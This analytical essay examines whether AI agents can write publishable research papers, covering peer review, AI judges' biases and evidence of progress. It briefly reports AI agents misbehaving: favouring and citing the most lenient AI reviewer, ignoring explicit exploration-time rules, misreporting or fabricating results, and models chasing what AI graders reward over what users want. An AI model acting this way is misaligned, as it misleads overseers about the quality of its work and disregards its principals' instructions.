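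Computer science also has an unusual public record of peer review. ICLR publishes its reviews and scores, which researchers have used to instruct AI reviewers, test them and find human papers for comparison. Philosophy journals normally keep reports private. Daily Nous reports that the editors of *Ethics* have also agreed not to use AI tools to assess submissions, and that its reviewers may not upload submissions to services that cannot keep them confidential.

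Public reviews make AI-written papers easier to evaluate in computer science, but it is less clear that they make the papers better. To test this, a journal could share past referee reports with the consent of authors and referees. Researchers could then have the same agent write philosophy papers with and without feedback from an AI reviewer that had been given those reports. If human referees rated the papers written with feedback more highly, that would support the idea that access to reviews improves AI-written papers.

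Review times also matter, because ICLR announces decisions about four months after its submission deadline, while journals can take much longer. A humanities paper written with a model from early 2026 might still be under review, and the model will be out of date when the decision arrives. If slow review were the main cause of the gap, the gap should shrink in 2027 as more decisions come in. A public register of submission dates and outcomes would show whether it does. But slow review cannot explain why Mounk never submitted his paper, or why there seem to be no comparable tests in history.

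### Archives and books that are not online

A historian may depend on letters that exist only on paper in an archive. An AI system cannot read them until someone scans them, and it may have no record that they exist. This lack of access explains the difference from computer science well for some kinds of history but poorly for philosophy, where most of the recent literature is online.

No published experiment seems to have measured how much missing sources weaken the history papers that models write. Historians could test this by choosing a question that depends on a collection that isn't online, then giving one agent scans of the documents and another only what is online. If the first agent's paper were far better, access would be the main obstacle. If both papers were poor, the agents would probably lack something else, such as the ability to judge why a letter's writer might be lying.

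### The author's own judgement

Many humanities editors value a paper partly because it contains its author's own thinking. Under the policy at *Ethics*, content that does not originate with the author may be "less desirable and publishable", other things being equal. In a discussion on Daily Nous, Martin Peterson imagined a philosopher who could solve an urgent moral problem only by having an AI system check an argument too complex for anyone to grasp. The philosopher would list the system as a co-author. Douglas Portmore, the journal's editor, confirmed that *Ethics* could not publish such a paper.

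The editor-in-chief of E-International Relations recalls that partly AI-generated submissions sometimes contained insights worth publishing, and that the editors published some of them. Under the new rule, they would reject those same pieces. A venue can therefore reject a paper because of how it was written, even when its content is good enough.

This explanation concerns willingness to publish, and researchers could test it directly. They could send identical papers to referees in philosophy and computer science who had agreed to take part in such experiments, and tell half of them that AI wrote the paper. If the label lowered scores more in philosophy than in computer science, the field's values would explain part of the gap, but not if it lowered them equally in both.

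### Should theory be easier for AI?

There is also a good argument that models should do better in philosophy and political theory than in experimental science, because theoretical papers need no new data and models have been trained on the canonical texts and centuries of commentary on them. Mounk's two-hour draft fits this view. So does the high share of AI writing in computer-science review articles and position papers, which mostly work with existing texts, although this share shows only that authors find models useful for such papers.

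The argument probably holds more for competence than for originality. A model trained on thousands of discussions of Mill will easily reproduce the usual points, and Mounk had to steer Claude away from them. A model can also misquote a familiar text. Referees for theory journals want new and convincing arguments, which may be hardest to find in the most familiar texts.

Researchers could separate these effects by having the same agent write about Mill and about a little-studied thinker whose works they supply in full. Specialists would score accuracy and originality separately, with human-written papers on both thinkers for comparison. If training data is an advantage, the agent's papers on Mill should be more accurate. If they are also less original, a model's familiarity with a thinker may help it write a competent draft but make that draft harder to publish.

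## Is the quality of AI-written papers still improving?

AI-written papers have probably become more accurate since 2024, but it is unclear whether they have become more original. The main published evidence of improvement comes from The AI Scientist's developers, who reported that the system's papers scored higher with newer models. Their data end in mid-2025. Since then, nobody appears to have given the same research tasks to several generations of models and had the same judges score every paper. There is also no good evidence that quality has stopped rising.

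### What would a plateau look like?

A plateau means that measured quality levels off even though researchers use newer models or more computing power. One disappointing model does not establish a plateau, because scores vary by chance and a company can release a poor model. Convincing evidence would be similar scores from several successive models, with enough papers from each to detect a worthwhile gain.

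To test whether quality has plateaued, researchers would give each new model the same tasks, with the same software and budget. They would keep every paper, because a team that discarded more drafts each year would seem to improve even if its model did not. A fixed panel of judges would score the papers without knowing which model wrote them. The judges would also rescore some old papers alongside the new ones to check that their standards had not shifted.

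Testing whether a newer model writes better papers takes more papers than most teams have produced. Zhang and colleagues report in ResearchArena that the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's scores for Claude Code's 39 papers had a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 0.70. If a newer model's scores varied as much, a rerun with another 39 papers would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 0.44 points. That is nearly twice the 0.25-point gap between the same reviewer's scores for accepted and rejected human papers. Detecting a 0.25-point gain equally reliably would take about 123 papers from each model.

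The share of papers that pass review is a poor measure of progress while it is close to zero. Suppose scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and a paper needs a 6 to pass. If the average rises from 2 to 3, the share that pass rises from about 0.003% to 0.13%, and a batch of 100 papers would probably contain no passing papers at either average. If the average rises from 5 to 6, the share rises from 16% to 50%. ResearchArena's result, in which none of 117 papers passed, is therefore compatible with steady improvement before and since.

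### How a judge can hide progress or imitate it

The table covers five hypothetical models, A to E, from oldest to newest. In the first three rows, the papers improve by one point on a 10-point scale with each new model, while in the last three they do not improve.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality of papers that improve | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Scores from a judge who is three points too generous | 8 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
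| Scores from a judge who notices a sixth of each gain | 5.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| True quality of papers that do not improve | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Scores from a judge who rewards ever smoother prose | 5.0 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Scores when a more generous judge takes over at model D | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |

The generous judge gives models C, D and E the top score, so they seem equally good. The judge who notices only a sixth of each gain could easily make all five models look equal, because differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are hard to distinguish from noise unless each model writes hundreds of papers. The judge who likes smooth prose reports steady progress where there is none, and changing judges makes the scores jump suddenly.

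Real AI reviewers have similar faults. The Stanford reviewer separates accepted from rejected ICLR papers only about a sixth as much as human reviewers do. Changing the judge can also have a much larger effect than in the table. Before choosing OpenAI's o4-mini for the Automated Reviewer, Lu and colleagues tried several models on human-written papers, of which ICLR had accepted about 35%. Their error rates imply that GPT-4o would have accepted 6% of these papers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 82%. Changing the instructions matters too. When they told o4-mini to reject papers if it was uncertain, it accepted 18% of the bad papers instead of 45%, but it rejected 41% of the good ones instead of 15%.

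Agents that judge their own work can report progress that others would not see. In ResearchArena, each agent scored its drafts and revised those that fell short. Kimi Code's scores for its own research ideas rose in every round of revision, by three points on average, yet it wrote the worst papers of the three agents.

Papers can appear to get worse when the AI verifiers that check them improve. The verifiers that Project APE tested went from detecting 30% of planted errors to 99%. If every paper had five errors, an early verifier would find 1.5 of them on average and a later one almost all five. The papers would seem to have become much worse, even though the number of errors in them had not changed.

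### The AI Scientist's scores by model

In *Nature*, Lu and colleagues report that The AI Scientist's papers scored higher with newer underlying language models. They plot thirteen labelled points, from GPT-4 in 2023 to Gemini 2.5 in mid-2025, including versions of Claude Sonnet, GPT-4o, o1 and o3. Each point is the average score of three papers from the early version of the system or six from the later version, which wrote up each of three ideas twice. The Automated Reviewer scored all the papers under the NeurIPS guidelines, where 4 means borderline reject and 5 means borderline accept.

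The correlation between score and release date is statistically significant (P < 0.00001). A correlation this strong would almost never arise by chance if newer models wrote no better papers. Release date accounts for about half of the variation in scores (R² = 0.517).

The reported P value makes the evidence look stronger than it is. If each of the thirteen points counted once, an R² of 0.517 would give a P value of about 0.006, which would still be good evidence that scores rose. Lu and colleagues reported a smaller value, so they must have counted individual papers or reviews as separate observations, although papers by the same model share many of its strengths and faults.

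Lu and colleagues do not report how steeply the scores rose, but other figures in the article and its supplement allow a rough estimate. The early version's papers, written with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), averaged between 2.9 and 3.4 on three topics, or about 3.1 overall. The later version's papers, written with Claude Sonnet 4 (released eleven months later), averaged between 3.2 and 4.0. The gain was thus between 0.1 and 0.9 points, and part of it may come from the redesigned system.

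If scores had kept rising at that rate for another year and a half, a typical paper would now score between 3.4 and 5.5. The lower figure would look like a plateau, and the upper one would be slightly better than borderline for a leading conference. The published data aren't enough to determine which figure is closer to the actual score.

The choice of models also affects the trend. In a separate comparison of four models, Llama 3.1 405B was the newest but scored worst, with averages between 1.1 and 1.3. The main plot includes only models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Release date indicates ability reasonably well among the leading companies' models, but poorly across all models.

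Sakana AI calls the result "a clear scaling law". In machine learning, that term usually means a formula that predicts performance from computing power or data over a very wide range. A line through thirteen points that uses release date instead of a direct measure of ability is a much weaker basis for prediction.

### Does more search help?

Lu and colleagues also tested whether papers improve when the system can try more experiments. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the code, with a budget of 4, 8, 16 or 32 attempts, split evenly between main experiments and ablations. For the smaller budgets, the system took the best of the first few main experiments from the full run and ran new ablations on it. Sharing experiments across budgets makes the comparison fairer because it reduces differences due to chance.

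Scores rose with the budget, but the plot only spans 3.2 to 4.0, so eight times as much search added at most 0.8 points, or 0.27 per doubling. At that rate, raising the average from 4 to 6 would take about another 180-fold increase in search. Anyone paying for the computing would see little difference between this and a plateau, even though scores kept rising.

The sample is also smaller than it seems, because the 30 reviews behind each average cover only six papers, with five reviews per paper, on only three ideas. If the five reviews of a paper always agreed, the true margin of error would be √5, or about 2.2, times as large as the one shown.

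Some of the gain may also come from bugs, since a longer search has more chances to hit on one that flatters the results.

### What follows from using the developers' own reviewer?

The Automated Reviewer scored the papers in both tests, so a change of reviewer is unlikely to explain the rise. But Lu and colleagues built this reviewer themselves and validated it mainly on human-written papers.

Lu and colleagues compared the Automated Reviewer with outside reviewers on AI-written papers only once, using the three workshop submissions. With its usual instructions, the Automated Reviewer rated all three below the standard for a conference. After Lu and colleagues adjusted the instructions for a workshop, it accepted only the paper that the human reviewers had also favoured. This is mildly encouraging, but picking one of the three at random would have given the same result a third of the time.

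Better prose could explain much of the trend. In Baumann and colleagues' test, rewriting alone raised AI scores by an average of 0.45 points. If rewriting affects the Automated Reviewer's scores similarly and newer models write more smoothly, prose could account for at least half of the gain between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.

AI reviewers' scores may be becoming a less reliable measure of paper quality. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026), which describes a system for coordinating research agents, warns that a system can learn to raise these scores without improving the research, as with any other metric. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, even if the user wanted something else. This is one blogger's impression, but if newer models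 are better at pleasing AI judges, scores will keep rising even if human readers see no improvement.

Human standards can also shift. Andrew Maynard rewrote Claude Fable 5's paper and then wondered whether his idea of a good academic paper was simply old-fashioned, as he describes in *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* (The Future of Being Human). A panel whose standards changed in this way would report progress even if the papers had not improved, so it should rescore old papers too.

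### Has anyone repeated a test?

Researchers rarely rerun old tests on new models, though that would be the obvious way to measure progress. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, lists several tests from 2024 and 2025 for which it found no later results. In one of them, PaperBench, agents had to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch. The best agent in early 2025 scored 21% overall, and 27% on a subset where people scored 41%. On other AI research tasks, agents beat human experts when time was short but lost to them when there was more time. Current models would probably do much better on these tests, but there are no published results showing how much better.

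ResearchArena would be especially easy to repeat, because Zhang and colleagues released the papers, code, logs, reviews and software so that others could track progress. However, no one appears to have published a rerun with newer agents.

Project APE might also have produced a useful series of results over time, since one AI judge compared its papers with articles from the same two journals. But the team stopped producing papers after about four months, and there seems to be no public breakdown of the results by month or model. The well-documented improvement in its verifiers shows progress in checking papers rather than writing them.

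The alphaXiv experiment lasted only twelve weeks, and the laboratories chose their own models, topics and budgets. A rise in scores between August and November could therefore have had many causes. The organisers published the full archive, so a later experiment could at least have the same judges score old and new papers together.

Another difficulty is that good research tasks can't be reused for long. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions from unpublished papers so that the agents could not look up the answers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* calls this method a shadow evaluation. Once the human papers are public, a newer model may find them online or have them in its training data, and a better score may only mean that it had access to the answer. Researchers would need new questions of similar difficulty each time, and it is hard to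 be sure that two open research questions are equally difficult.

### Tests of models from 2026

In the best recent comparison, by Lee and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra attempted the same 15 follow-up studies. Sol passed the integrity check on 6 and Astra on 11. If the papers were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 14% of the time. Sol and Astra are also separate product lines, so the gain may not come only from the newer generation. Astra was also the judge. The result still suggests more honest reporting, but no agent met all the scientists' conditions, so the test provides little evidence about progress towards a complete, publishable paper.

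Kirgis and colleagues found no significant fabrication in the two papers by Claude Opus 4.8. In ResearchArena, the older Opus 4.6 had misreported results or methods in 31% of its papers. Two papers are too few to confirm this apparent improvement, because even if Opus 4.8 misreported as often as Opus 4.6, there would be a 48% chance (0.69²) that both were clean.

The same agents used their extra abilities with poor judgement, which faster coding would not fix. Over ten rounds of revision on one paper, the agent's own reviews never recommended acceptance, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents then gave the most weight to the most lenient of several outside AI reviewers and cited it in their final reports. They also ignored explicit rules about how long to spend exploring ideas, according to AI as Normal Technology.

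*ScientistTwo* (2026) reports much better results from a newer automated system. Its papers reportedly meet the acceptance threshold of leading AI conferences, though not the standard of the papers those conferences highlight. They also scored higher than earlier AI-written papers, including some that Agents4Science had accepted. But the comparison relied on the Stanford reviewer, which recommends accepting about half of the papers that ICLR rejects, so passing it is weak evidence that a human committee would accept a paper. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* cites another study in which only 10 of 37 AI-written manuscripts passed an automated review, and people found fabricated or unsupported claims even among the accepted ones.

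### Rigour, novelty and significance

Papers can improve in some qualities and decline in others with little change in their overall score. In ResearchArena, Codex scored best on reproducibility and the integrity of its results, while Claude Code scored best on novelty and significance. A team that switched from Claude Code to Codex would have produced more reliable but less original papers, with almost the same average score from reviewers who saw the files.

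Rigour is the quality most likely to have improved. Researchers know how to prevent many invented references and how to trace numbers to their source, and newer models passed more of Lee and colleagues' integrity checks. An agent can also practise rigour by itself, by rerunning a program or comparing a table with a results file. Progress may still be uneven, since all the agents in ResearchArena got their lowest scores for experimental rigour.

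There is less evidence of progress in novelty. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of AI-generated research ideas. In it, 6,749 scientists in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science rated ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. Non-reasoning models, which answer without first working through the problem, kept producing similar ideas. This finding is about ideas rather than finished papers, and about an older type of model. But the alphaXiv agents of late 2026, which could choose their own hypotheses, also introduced far fewer new concepts than people did. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports that the agents often cited work by their own group, which could further narrow what they study.

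Novelty is also harder to track than rigour because it depends on what others have published. An idea that was new in 2025 may be familiar by 2027, particularly if thousands of agents use the same few models and propose similar projects. A model could therefore get lower novelty scores over time without becoming less capable.

Some of the weakness may come from how people set up the agents. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* found that the kind of research an agent produced changed with the one or two sentences describing its area and with the procedure for forming the question. If setup is part of the problem, developers could improve novelty without waiting for a better model.

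Significance is the hardest quality to measure, because other researchers may need years to find out whether a result is useful. AI judges can only guess from the text, so any series of scores for new papers would include only a prediction of their importance. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that people still had to go through the alphaXiv agents' studies to decide which results deserved attention.

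### What do researchers expect?

Lu and colleagues think their results strongly imply that future versions of The AI Scientist will be much better, since its underlying models keep improving. They add that some weaknesses, such as confident false statements, have been surprisingly hard to fix, and that it is unclear whether AI can make great conceptual leaps. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) is more optimistic and calls the present system "a floor, not a ceiling". That is almost certainly right, because developers can always go back to an older version if a new one is worse, but it doesn't indicate how much better these systems can get.

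According to Times Higher Education, the alphaXiv study also expects stronger models to make fewer coding errors, but argues that original questions and lasting conclusions still depend on people. That view describes current agents well, but it isn't a strong reason to think models can't learn to ask better questions.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones, though they still expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. Their view fits the contrast between the mathematical proofs of late 2026 and the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers rejected. That contrast is evidence of a gap, but to show that the gap is growing, researchers would have to measure AI's performance on both kinds of task at least twice.

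The main disagreement is about whether research judgement will improve along with coding and mathematics. Developers can train a model on millions of problems that a program can mark, but no program can mark whether a research question is worth asking. They could use human ratings or AI reviewers instead, though this risks training models to please the reviewer. But a model that makes fewer mistakes can test more ideas and learn which ones fail, so better execution may also lead to better questions. Repeated shadow evaluations would be a good test. Kapoor and colleagues' view will look stronger if agents in 2027 still abandon their best ideas after one weak experiment, while Lu and colleagues' forecast will look stronger if expert reviewers start accepting the papers.

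### AI's share of research at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Two leading laboratories gave different accounts of how much AI contributes to their research. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate used ratings from Anthropic's own models, so it has the same weakness as other scores from AI judges.

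In October, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, sounded more optimistic in an interview published in late November, calling AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International.

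Neither company measured the quality of research papers. Their reports conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic estimated the share of work that AI led, while Google DeepMind looked at how fast its research as a whole was moving. Even if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took people as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74).
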